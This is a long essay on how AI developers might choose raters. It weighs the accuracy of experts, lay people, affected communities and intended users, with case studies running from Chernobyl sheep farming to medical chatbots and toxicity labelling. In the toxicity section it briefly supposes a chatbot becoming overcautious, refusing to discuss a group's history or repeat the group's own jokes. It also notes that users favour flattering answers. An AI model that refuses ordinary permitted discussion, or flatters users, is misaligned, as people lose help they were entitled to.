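A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In three of the real results, workers averaged 1,602 points when they received 40 cents whatever their score, 1,848 when they read about other people's high scores, and 2,136 when they got 40 cents only for reaching 2,000. A forecaster who predicted 1,302, 1,548 and 1,836 would be 300 points too low each time but would rank the three results correctly.

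The difference matters for AI ratings because rating forms require both kinds of judgment. To pick the better of two answers, a rater only has to rank them. To decide whether an answer is safe enough to send, the rater has to know what level of safety is enough, and raters who are good at the first task may be very bad at the second. One experiment on key-pressing can't establish this for medical advice. The ranking result also deserves a little less weight than the result on size, because DellaVigna and Pope hadn't planned to measure ranking and added it after seminar audiences suggested it.

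Among the academics, the usual marks of expertise didn't improve accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Frequently cited researchers were less accurate than others, although the experts had expected the most-cited among them to do better. Having written a paper on the topic of a treatment made no measurable difference, and the data were precise enough to rule out an improvement of even 8 points. Having used the same site for one's own research didn't help either.

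DellaVigna and Pope found that one trial question predicted people's accuracy better than their CVs did. They looked at each person's forecast for the treatment that paid 4 cents per 100 points. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on that treatment were about 30 points closer on average on the others, compared with only 9 points for academics. Combining this with measures of effort and confidence, they selected the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15% on forecasts that hadn't been used to choose them. The best fifth of the online workers roughly matched the academics. Offering workers more money for accuracy didn't make them more accurate, so a developer would do better to spend the money on finding good raters than on bonuses.

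### Diagnoses, politics and replications

Experts are not always more accurate than lay people, even in diagnosis, where training seems likely to help. In 1959 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed clinical psychologists and hospital secretaries drawings from a test in which patients copy simple geometric figures, and asked them to tell which patients had brain damage. The psychologists were no more accurate than the secretaries.

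One explanation is that the psychologists had rarely found out whether their earlier readings of such drawings were right. Another is that people apply what they know inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a later study in which Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it gave the same scores the same weight every time. The comparison with secretaries shows that training had not made the psychologists more accurate at making this judgment from the drawings, but it doesn't show that secretaries should make diagnoses.

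In 2005, Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of political forecasting, for which he had collected experts' predictions over many years. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts predicted long-range political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They conclude that predicting such events is impossible because history depends on accidents that no one can foresee.

"Untrained" can mislead here, because Tetlock mainly compared experts with other experts forecasting outside their specialty, such as a scholar of one region answering questions about another. They were lay in the narrow sense, but highly educated and well informed. Tetlock also tested undergraduates who had read only short briefings, and they did clearly worse than the experts. Some knowledge therefore helped, even if it was only knowledge of how often things stay as they are. The study gives a developer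 a reason to consider a well-read generalist in place of a specialist, but not to accept anyone who signs up.

Laypeople have also done fairly well at judging social science. In 2020 Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers gave people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of well-known studies and asked which would replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would find the same effect. They did better than chance, and better still when they were told how strong the original evidence was. This is evidence that laypeople can recognise some implausible findings, but the experiment had no expert group, so it doesn't show whether they do this as well as researchers.

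### What closeness to a field adds

These results should not be taken as typical of expertise. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts within their field better than lay people do, even though reputation was a poor guide to accuracy in their own data. In *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, an experiment on a complex problem, experts picked fewer but more useful pieces of information than novices and reached more accurate judgments. The authors expected the gap to be widest on moderately structured problems, because novices can also solve very clear problems and an expert's experience may add little on very unclear ones.

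In a 2017 study, Danielle Li examined how the US National Institutes of Health chose which medical research to fund. She identified reviewers who worked close to an applicant's area by whether they had cited the applicant's earlier work, and she judged the quality of proposals by the research that later came out of them. Reviewers were better at telling good proposals from bad ones when the work was close to their own, but they were also biased in its favour. Overall, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with more distant reviewers could have made funding decisions worse.

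A programmer who maintains a popular piece of software will catch errors in AI answers about it that other programmers miss, but she may also mark down answers that recommend a rival product. Replacing her with someone who has never used either product would remove the bias, but it would also remove the knowledge. It would be better to keep her, hide the product names where possible, and have someone else also rate the answers that recommend the rival. If she consistently marks those answers down by about a point, the AI developer can add the point back, but no such correction can supply knowledge that a rater lacks.

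### Forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested AI experts' predictions. In 2022 it ran a long tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted events in AI and other fields. Many of the short-range questions now have known answers.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. For example, they thought an AI system was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but this happened in July of that year. The AI experts were less wrong about AI progress because the superforecasters had expected it to be even slower. Across all resolved questions, including those outside AI, neither group was clearly more accurate. Knowing the field seems to have helped the experts somewhat in predicting its progress, but they still underestimated it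 by a large margin.

There is less evidence about the public's accuracy. Surveys usually ask people about their hopes and fears, or about the distant future, so we can seldom check their answers against what happens. The same institute found that superforecasters were more accurate than a large sample of the public on questions about politics, economics and other current events, but we can't infer from that how the two groups would compare on AI.

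Accuracy on the resolved questions also had no clear relation to how dangerous people thought AI would be in the long run. Being right about a mathematics contest in 2025 shows some skill at forecasting benchmarks three years ahead, but it doesn't show that someone can forecast AI's effects on the world in 2100. Forecasters also won't get feedback on that longer forecast in time to improve.

### A short test for claimed expertise

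Before paying more for an expert rater, a developer can ask:

1. Are there cues in the answer, or facts the rater can look up, that reliably separate good answers from bad ones?
2. Has this person made this same judgment many times and soon found out whether it was right, or can she draw on research by people who did?
3. On items with known outcomes, does she beat the cheaper rater on the measure that matters, whether that is order, size or a pass mark?
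4. Does she have a stake in the result?

Suppose raters must predict whether bug fixes written by an AI system will work. Faulty fixes tend to go wrong in familiar ways, and an experienced programmer has reviewed hundreds of them and seen test results within minutes, so she easily passes the first two questions. For the third, the developer runs hidden tests on 400 fixes and asks her and a cheaper rater with one programming course to predict the results. She gets 320 right (80%) and he gets 280 (70%). With this many fixes, chance typically moves the gap between two raters by about 3 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is good evidence that she is more accurate. With only 50 fixes, chance would typically move it by about 9 points, and the same gap could easily be luck.

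If tests exist for every fix, the developer can run them and needs neither rater. The trial is useful because it supports trusting her on similar fixes that have no tests. It is much weaker evidence that she can tell which code will still be easy to maintain in three years. If she also wrote the project's style guide, the developer should check that she isn't failing sound fixes just because they don't follow it.

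Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to cut off contact with his brother, and the task is to pick the reply that will leave him better off in five years. The developer is considering hiring a family therapist with 20 years' experience, but has no items with known outcomes to test her on. Families differ a great deal, and she will never learn what happened to this man. She may not know how most of her own clients fared after five years either, or how they would have fared with different advice. The developer could compare her choices with those of four other therapists, but if all five agreed, that might only reflect similar training.

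The therapist fails the test on the question as asked, but a lay rater would too, so her failure is no reason to prefer a lay rater. The developer can ask her a narrower question, such as whether the reply overlooked signs of violence that the man had mentioned, and test her on invented conversations in which the signs are known to be present or absent. It could also collect outcomes by giving consenting users one of two acceptable replies at random and asking them six months later how things had gone. This would be slow and the answers would be noisy, but after a few thousand answers the developer could test a therapist's judgments against them.

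## Finding knowledge that local people have and experts lack

If we test only people who claim expertise, we can miss others whose local knowledge matters just as much. Local people can also be confidently wrong about their own surroundings. A long dispute over sheep in north-west England contains examples of both.

### The three-week ban

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks.

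Three weeks seemed long enough because a lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days. If it eats only clean grass, its level after *t* days is

$$C(t) = C_0 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/12}$$

where *C*₀ is the level at the start. After 21 days about 30% is left, so a lamb at 1,500 would fall to about 450, and even a lamb at 3,300 would end up just under the limit.

But the grass stayed contaminated. Government scientists had expected the soil to trap the caesium and keep it out of new growth, as the lowland clays in earlier studies had done. The fells are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and roots keep taking it up. A lamb that takes in as much caesium each day as it excretes will never fall below the limit. On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite. The original restrictions across the UK covered about 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep, roughly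 a fifth of the national flock.

The farmers did not spot the mistake about the soil. The sociologist Brian Wynne writes in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the best-known account of the affair, that the mistake became apparent over the next two years, as people tried to find out why levels had stayed high. Some ecologists told him they had known about the problem and warned the government, whose advisers thought more like physicists. If the ecologists were right, the ministry could have avoided its largest error by listening to different scientists.

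### What the farmers knew

Wynne and two colleagues interviewed more than 50 people, mainly farmers and their families, but also officials and scientists. The farmers were quite reserved about the science of caesium but spoke bluntly when discussing sheep.

Hill lambs spend the summer on the fells and come down to the valley for a few weeks of fattening before sale. Officials advised farmers to keep them in the valley longer, because the grass there was cleaner. Farmers knew there wasn't nearly enough of it. One said the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days", and others explained that hungry ewes would produce fewer good lambs the following year. Another official suggested that contamination levels would drop once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but the farmer who heard this had never known a sheep to eat straw.

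The farmers lost money because this knowledge was ignored. From August they could sell contaminated sheep if they marked them with paint, but the buyer could not slaughter the animals until they were clean. Marked sheep fetched very little, so scientists advised farmers to wait for contamination to fall. It stayed high, and those who waited missed the deadline for compensation. Meanwhile, many lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, kept them on clean grass and resold them at a large profit.

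The farmers also noticed how uncertain the measurements were. An inspector had to hold a radiation counter against the rear of a live sheep, and sheep jump about. On one farm 13 or 14 animals failed, so the inspector tested them again and got the number down to three. The farmer reasonably concluded that the readings were less exact than official statements made them sound. (Retesting only the failures will also lower the count by itself, because some of the sheep that passed would have failed a second test.)

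Researchers also spread bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, on hillside plots to see whether sheep grazing there would absorb less caesium. They fenced the sheep in to keep each group on its own plot. Farmers said this would ruin the experiment, because fell sheep are used to roaming over open land and lose condition behind a fence. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

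The published results are less clear. *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989) reported that caesium in the sheep fell. But on the plots that received repeated doses of bentonite, the ewes ate 39% less and lost 18% of their body weight. The farmers had warned that the sheep would waste. Wynne acknowledges in a note that the researchers thought the bentonite might be to blame, but he objects that they overlooked the fences. If the other groups were fenced in too, the bentonite seems the more likely cause, because the reported loss was on the heavily treated plots. The farmers probably deserve credit for a sensible warning, but the trial doesn't prove that their explanation was right.

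### What the farmers suspected about Sellafield

The area that stayed under restriction in Cumbria was a crescent of high ground close to Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the coast. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and scattered caesium over much the same hills. Many farmers suspected that the contamination had come from Sellafield and that Chernobyl was a convenient excuse. One pointed out that on a winter's day, steam from the cooling towers drifted onto the part of the fells where the readings were highest.

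The farmers had other reasons to believe in a local source. The authorities had kept much about the fire secret, and when farmers asked for measurements of the fell tops from before 1986, the ministry sent figures from after Chernobyl and then figures from the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had measured the nearby uplands. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the farmers' belief, because it went against their financial interests and some had relatives who worked at the plant.

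Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart. Fallout contains caesium-137, which takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, and caesium-134, which takes about two. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained 0.53 units of caesium-134 for every unit of caesium-137, while almost no caesium-134 was left from 1957. The ratio *R* in a soil sample, corrected for decay since the accident, therefore gives Chernobyl's share of the caesium-137:

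$$\text{Chernobyl share} = \frac{R}{0.53}$$

A ratio of 0.53 would mean that Chernobyl was the only source, and 0.265 would mean that it supplied half. For at least a year, government scientists told public meetings that this test showed Sellafield was not to blame.

Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*, applied the method at two restricted sites in west Cumbria and found that older caesium made up 59% of the caesium-137 at one and 44% at the other. Farmers who thought that a good deal of it was there before Chernobyl were right, though others wrongly thought that none of it came from Chernobyl. The older share also includes fallout from nuclear weapons tests, which the ratio can't distinguish from fallout from the 1957 fire, so these figures don't show how much came from Sellafield. Because more of the old caesium had sunk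 below the roots, Chernobyl's share was probably larger in the grass that the sheep ate than in the soil.

Some farmers went further and said the authorities had known about the old contamination and were waiting for something else to blame. Wynne found the question of who had known what extremely complicated and left it open.

### How the restrictions ended

By 1990 about 90% of the restricted farms in England and Wales had been released from restrictions. The rest had to wait much longer, partly because a farm could be released only after every sheep in the flock had passed a test in summer, when contamination was highest, two years running. In early 2012, 327 farms in north Wales and 8 in Cumbria were still restricted.

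The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over from the ministry, then reconsidered what it was testing for. In *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* (2011), Field explains that the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram was never the point at which meat becomes dangerous. Harm depends on the dose a person receives over time, and people eat meat from many sheep. Suppose every sheep on one farm measures 700, while on another 98 in every 100 measure 300 and two measure 1,400. Only the second farm breaks the limit, but its average is about 320, so someone who buys all their lamb from the first farm takes in more than twice as much caesium as someone who buys the same amount from the second.

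Inspectors tested sheep straight off the fells in the summers of 2010 and 2011. Only 4 of 78 farms had any animals above the limit, and the highest reading was 1,433. Field then estimated the dose to an unusually exposed customer, an adult who eats 20 kilograms of lamb a year, all from one restricted farm. If all of it were exactly at the limit, the sum would be

$$20\ \text{kg} \times 1{,}000\ \text{Bq/kg} \times 0.000013\ \text{mSv/Bq} = 0.26\ \text{mSv}$$

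The millisievert (mSv) measures radiation dose by the harm it can do, and the usual reference level for this kind of long-term exposure is 1 mSv a year. Estimates based on the real readings ranged from under 0.05 to 0.21 mSv, depending on the farm. The controls were barely reducing this already small dose.

The agency consulted the public, and some farmers, mostly Welsh, opposed lifting the controls. Wearne told the agency's board in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (2012) that these farmers accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers wouldn't understand this and that Welsh lamb's reputation would suffer. The board went ahead, and the restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years. Nisbet reports that the agency received no adverse comment from consumers, though that doesn't show what happened to sales. The farmers' experience could not have settled whether the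 lamb was safe to eat, because that took thousands of measurements and a model of what people buy and eat.

### Wynne against Collins and Evans

Wynne explains the dispute mainly in terms of trust. He argues that people judge scientific advice together with the institution that gives it and how that institution has treated them before. The farmers remembered the secrecy about 1957. They had just heard scientists say that Chernobyl would have no effect and then that the ban would last three weeks, and nobody had admitted to a mistake, so they had good reason to doubt the next confident statement. They were also used to unpredictable weather and prices, and distrusted people who never sounded unsure. But they came to trust scientists at a nearby research institute, who were open about uncertainty and listened to them.

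Others have cited the case as proof of "lay expertise". In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans object that the phrase makes no sense, because a layperson is by definition not an expert. In their view, the farmers were experts in hill sheep who had no certificates, and the dispute was between two groups of specialists. The case therefore doesn't show that members of the public in general know better than scientists, or even know anything useful about the matter.

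Collins and Evans separate the farmers' knowledge from their rights with a thought experiment in which London financiers buy the farms as a weekend retreat just before Chernobyl and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers would gain the right to be heard as owners of the sheep, but the farmers would still have all the knowledge of sheep. Collins and Evans apply the same reasoning to scientists, arguing that a physicist who has never worked on caesium in soil has no more authority on it than any other citizen.

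They also think the public sometimes has too much influence. In 1984 Britain's electricity board invited the public to watch it crash a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would be convinced by nothing. But the organisers had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and the wheels of its wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Other experts noticed this, but the spectators didn't know that these parts were missing.

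Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and restated his position in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008). He denies ever believing that the public knows better than scientists, and he accepts that scientists know more about technical questions in their own fields. His complaint is about who decides which questions to ask. When officials call something a "risk issue", they assume that people are worried only about risk, and then treat anyone who still objects as ignorant of the science. He thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is, even without the expertise to calculate a dose.

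Collins and Evans are right about what the evidence shows. Nothing in it suggests that a random sample of Cumbrians would have known how fast lambs strip a valley, or that a farmer's knowledge of grazing made him an expert on isotopes. But Wynne has a good point that the scientists and farmers needed answers to different questions. In the summer of 1986 scientists were asking when the lambs' radioactivity would fall below 1,000 becquerels, while the farmers needed to know how to get through the autumn without ruining next year's flock. Even a perfect answer to the first question wouldn't have answered the second. This case can't settle whether every citizen should help to frame such questions, because that is a matter of political principle.

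Collins and Evans also suggest a practical remedy that didn't require the farmers to become radiation scientists. Someone on the scientists' side had to learn enough about hill farming to understand them, or a go-between had to translate. Nobody did this in the first summer. Later, farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them, and Nisbet credits this with restoring some of the farmers' confidence.

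### Whales under the ice

In 1977 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop Alaska's native communities, including the Iñupiat, from hunting bowhead whales. Government scientists believed that only between 600 and about 2,000 bowheads remained off Alaska. They had counted from the edge of the sea ice in spring, as the whales swam north along channels of open water.

Iñupiat whalers said that the count missed most of the whales, because whales also travelled under the ice far from shore and broke through it with their heads to breathe. They said whales kept passing even when the channel near the coast closed and the scientists saw none. Harry Brower Sr., an experienced whaler, explained this to researchers working for the local government, who decided to test it. During the 1980s the researchers lowered underwater microphones through the ice to track the whales' calls, flew surveys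 offshore, and found the whales where the whalers had said they were.

By 1993 the estimate had risen to about 8,000. Part of the increase was real population growth, so comparing this figure directly with the one from 1977 makes the whalers look more accurate than they were. For a fairer comparison, George and colleagues reanalysed the early counts in 2004 and allowed for whales that the observers couldn't see. They estimated the 1978 population at nearly 4,800, with a wide margin of error, which is still more than twice the highest official figure.

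The whalers badly wanted to keep hunting, so officials had an obvious reason to discount what they said. That interest justified checking their claim, but it didn't make it false.

### AIDS patients and the design of trials

*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how AIDS activists in the United States challenged the way researchers tested new drugs in the late 1980s. Many trials gave half the participants a placebo, barred participants from taking other medicines, and excluded anyone whose condition might complicate the results. The activists, many of whom had AIDS or had friends in the trials, knew that participants were breaking the rules, which made the trials less rigorous than they looked. Some participants had their capsules analysed to find out whether they contained the drug, some shared pills with people who might be on placebo, and others secretly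 took forbidden medicines because they were afraid of dying of pneumonia.

Sharing pills makes an effective drug look weaker than it is. Suppose that 40% of patients fall seriously ill without a drug and 20% with it. If half of the placebo group secretly gets a full dose from friends and nobody else goes short, 30% of that group falls ill, and the measured benefit drops from 20 percentage points to 10. (These numbers are invented.)

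The activists proposed broader entry rules and fewer restrictions on other medicines, so people would have less reason to cheat. They learned enough statistics and virology to argue the case in the researchers' language, which Collins and Evans think is why they got further than the sheep farmers. Government statisticians found many of the proposals sensible, and in 1990 a group of them published recommendations on AIDS trials that endorsed several. People with AIDS also gained seats on the committees that planned the trials. This is weaker evidence than the whale count, because it shows that the activists persuaded specialists, not that the redesigned trials gave more accurate answers.

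The same community was less reliable about which drugs worked. Many patients imported dextran sulfate, a drug sold in Japan for other purposes, and activists pressed the authorities to make it available. In 1989 Lorentsen and colleagues found that the body absorbs hardly any of an oral dose. Patients could see how people in a trial behaved, but not whether a pill was reaching the bloodstream. Someone who felt better for a month after taking one might have improved anyway.

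### Parents and the MMR vaccine

In a 1998 paper, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, most of them autistic. The parents of eight linked the start of these problems to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Many other parents told similar stories, and over the next few years the share of British children who got the vaccine fell from about 92% to 80%. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after the medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

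Some autistic children lose words and social skills in their second year, and their parents often notice before any doctor does. In 2005, Werner and Dawson compared home videos from children's first and second birthdays and could see the change that parents had described.

But British children get their first dose of MMR shortly after their first birthday, just before this kind of loss usually begins. Suppose that 600,000 children a year have the vaccine at 13 months, that one in 500 loses words during the following year, and that the losses are spread evenly over the 12 months. Then 100 families a year will see their child's speech fade within a month of the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect. The connection will seem obvious to each family, but none of them can see what would have happened to their child without the vaccine.

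Parents' memories made the pattern look stronger. In 2002 Andrews and colleagues compared parents whose children were diagnosed with autism before the publicity about MMR with parents whose children were diagnosed afterwards. The later group more often remembered the problems starting soon after the injection. Hundreds of such accounts therefore can't be treated as independent observations, because the same publicity could have influenced many of them.

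The best check is to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, as Hviid and colleagues did in 2019 for 657,461 children born in Denmark. The autism rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among the others, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.02, so any overall increase would have to be very small. If the vaccine harmed only a few susceptible children, an average could hide it, so the researchers also looked separately at children with autistic siblings and at the period just after vaccination. They found no increase in either.

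### When local knowledge is reliable

The successful claims came from people who had watched the same thing many times. A hill farmer sees his valley grass run short every year, and a whaler spends every spring on the ice. Both find out quickly when they are wrong, which is one of the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition. A parent usually sees only one child develop autism. Combining many parents' stories doesn't make up for this, because families have no story to tell about the MMR vaccine if their child had it and stayed well, or lost words without having it.

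The claims also stayed close to what people had seen. "Whales pass when the channel is closed" describes an observation. "The vaccine caused this" and "Sellafield did this" are claims about hidden causes, and checking them requires a comparison or an instrument that the observer doesn't have. Local knowledge is limited by place as well. Collins and Evans point out that people who live next to a proposed quarry will know exactly what it would spoil, but may know nothing about who needs the stone elsewhere.

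The same person can therefore be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, as the AIDS activists were, and this also applies to affected people who rate AI output. It makes more sense to judge their claims separately than to decide whether to trust the whole group, although officials tend to judge the group. In Cumbria, officials seem to have treated the farmers' remarks about grass and their theories about Sellafield as equally amateur. But someone who believed the farmers about everything would have concluded that Chernobyl had nothing to do with the contamination.

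These cases became famous partly because they ended dramatically, so they don't show how often local people are right. Wynne also heard many of the farmers' warnings after events had proved them right, when the wrong predictions may have been forgotten. A later check separates the good claims from the merely plausible ones, but it usually comes too late to help with the decision.

A small test can sometimes reveal local knowledge early. Before spreading any clay in the bentonite trial, the researchers could have fenced 20 ewes on untreated hillside, left 20 similar ones to roam, and weighed them all after a month. The test would have cost very little and shown whether the farmers were right about fences.

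## Choosing intended users and affected people as raters

A pharmacist can check a dose without meeting the patient, but she is less able to judge whether the patient will understand the answer and act on it correctly, or whether an expression demeans a group she doesn't belong to. For these questions, a developer may need patients or members of the group as raters, much as the ministry needed the sheep farmers' knowledge of the grass.

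### How well experts predict beginners

In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a beginner would take to learn tasks such as saving a voicemail on a mobile phone, then a fairly new device. According to a summary by OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Asking them to remember learning the skill themselves didn't help, and neither did giving them a list of common beginner problems. The experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, but they didn't know how hard each step would be for a beginner.

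One reason may be that people who struggle with a question can guess that others will too, and learning the answer removes that clue. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they tried to answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of people would know it without studying. The true figure, from a separate group of 100, averaged 44%. Between the first and third rounds, the students' own accuracy rose from 43% to 88%, and their average overestimate grew from 9 to 12 percentage points. They also became slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the true figures fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

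These changes are small, and three rounds of trivia don't make anyone an expert. But Tullis and Feder also cite earlier experiments in which warnings and financial incentives failed to remove the bias, so telling a pharmacist to imagine that she is a patient probably won't help much. Her confidence that an explanation is good may not help either. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), well-educated people generally judged accurately how well they could explain things, but overestimated themselves in the field they had studied most.

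### Medical chatbots with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between a good answer and a good result. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant.

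The researchers then recruited 1,298 members of the UK public and gave each of them one or two scenarios. Some consulted one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots' underlying models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
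|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With each of the three chatbots, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. That would be about 47% of the control group if a third of chatbot users named one.

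Information went missing at two points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more later. Participants also often left relevant conditions out of their answers even when a chatbot had named them. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

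In one scenario the patient has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor reviewing the first conversation could say that the stiff neck alone should have prompted more concern. But she couldn't know that the participant had left out the sudden onset, whereas the researchers knew because they had the scenario.

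The drop from about 95% to a third probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a model that listed five conditions had more chances than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because both models and participants had to pick one of five options. The gap was smaller on that measure. The models alone averaged 56.3%, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users could have been due to chance.

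All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the gap could be smaller today. But the cheaper tests that developers often use would not have revealed the gap in 2024 either. The models generally did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases people using a model scored below 20% where the model itself scored above 80% on the exam. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on this task were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

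### Watching people use a system and asking what they think of it

A developer that recruits the right users but asks only for their opinions can wrongly conclude that a model is helping them. In the medical experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. But they chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and named relevant conditions less often. The comparison is imperfect because most of the control group hadn't just used a chatbot. Users of the other two models were also no more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots.

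Simplified texts raise the same issue. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various sciences preferred an AI system's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But some simplifications replaced exact terms, such as "NP-hard" (a precise claim about how difficult a computing problem is), with vaguer ones, and a reader who finds the new sentence easy may not notice the lost precision.

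In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested understanding instead. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original or simplified texts on subjects such as law, biology and finance, then asked them multiple-choice questions. People who read the simplified texts scored about 4% higher overall, and they still scored higher when they couldn't look back at the text. The two experiments used different texts and readers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a large majority can prefer a version that improves understanding modestly.

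Suppose a chatbot correctly tells patients on warfarin, "Do not take ibuprofen." Twenty patients rate the answer for clarity and give it an average of 4.7 out of 5. The developer then shows each patient six boxes from a pharmacy and asks which ones are safe to take. Seven of them choose a cold remedy that lists ibuprofen in small print on the back. The patients rated the answer honestly. They understood the sentence but didn't know that it applied to the cold remedy, and people can't report a mistake they don't know they are making. A pharmacist rating the answer might miss the problem too, because she already knows that the remedy contains ibuprofen.

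Observation is slower and more expensive than a rating form, and it is sometimes unnecessary. If the developer wants to know whether patients find the answer patronising, it can just ask them. But opinions are weak evidence that an answer works, especially since users tend to like answers that flatter them.

### Whether an expression demeans a group

Developers assessing offensive language often want to know how the people it describes react. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, measured how well outsiders predict that reaction. They had 828 people in the United States rate 6,822 short posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to the group. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

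Outsiders mostly overlooked insults in posts about Asian people, but in posts about Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and women, they more often saw harm where members of the group saw none. A chatbot trained on outsiders' ratings could therefore become too cautious, for example by refusing to discuss a group's history or repeat the group's own jokes.

Panels of three often disagree by chance, so the 27.5% figure doesn't measure the share of posts that outsiders misunderstand. If 70% of a group find a post toxic, two panels of three from that same group will reach opposite majority verdicts 34% of the time. But chance can't easily explain why outsiders were stricter about some groups and more lenient about others. The posts were also AI-generated. When the researchers added invented comments before and after each post, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but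 rose for the other six groups, so missing context explains only some of the difference.

Experience also affects ratings within a group. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how AI models treat disability, four raters judged how harmful various prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they put the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Each gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. Four people are too few to rule out coincidence, and the test included no non-disabled raters for comparison.

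Earlier research on toxic language found that raters' unfamiliarity with a dialect can bias a system trained on their labels. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In 2022 they found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

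The first of these results suggests that telling existing raters more about what they are reading would be a cheaper remedy than recruiting new ones. But that won't help much with a rater who knows the dialect and dislikes the people who speak it. An outsider given this information also still won't know how a particular joke sounds to someone who has heard it all her life.

### Disagreement, representation and burden

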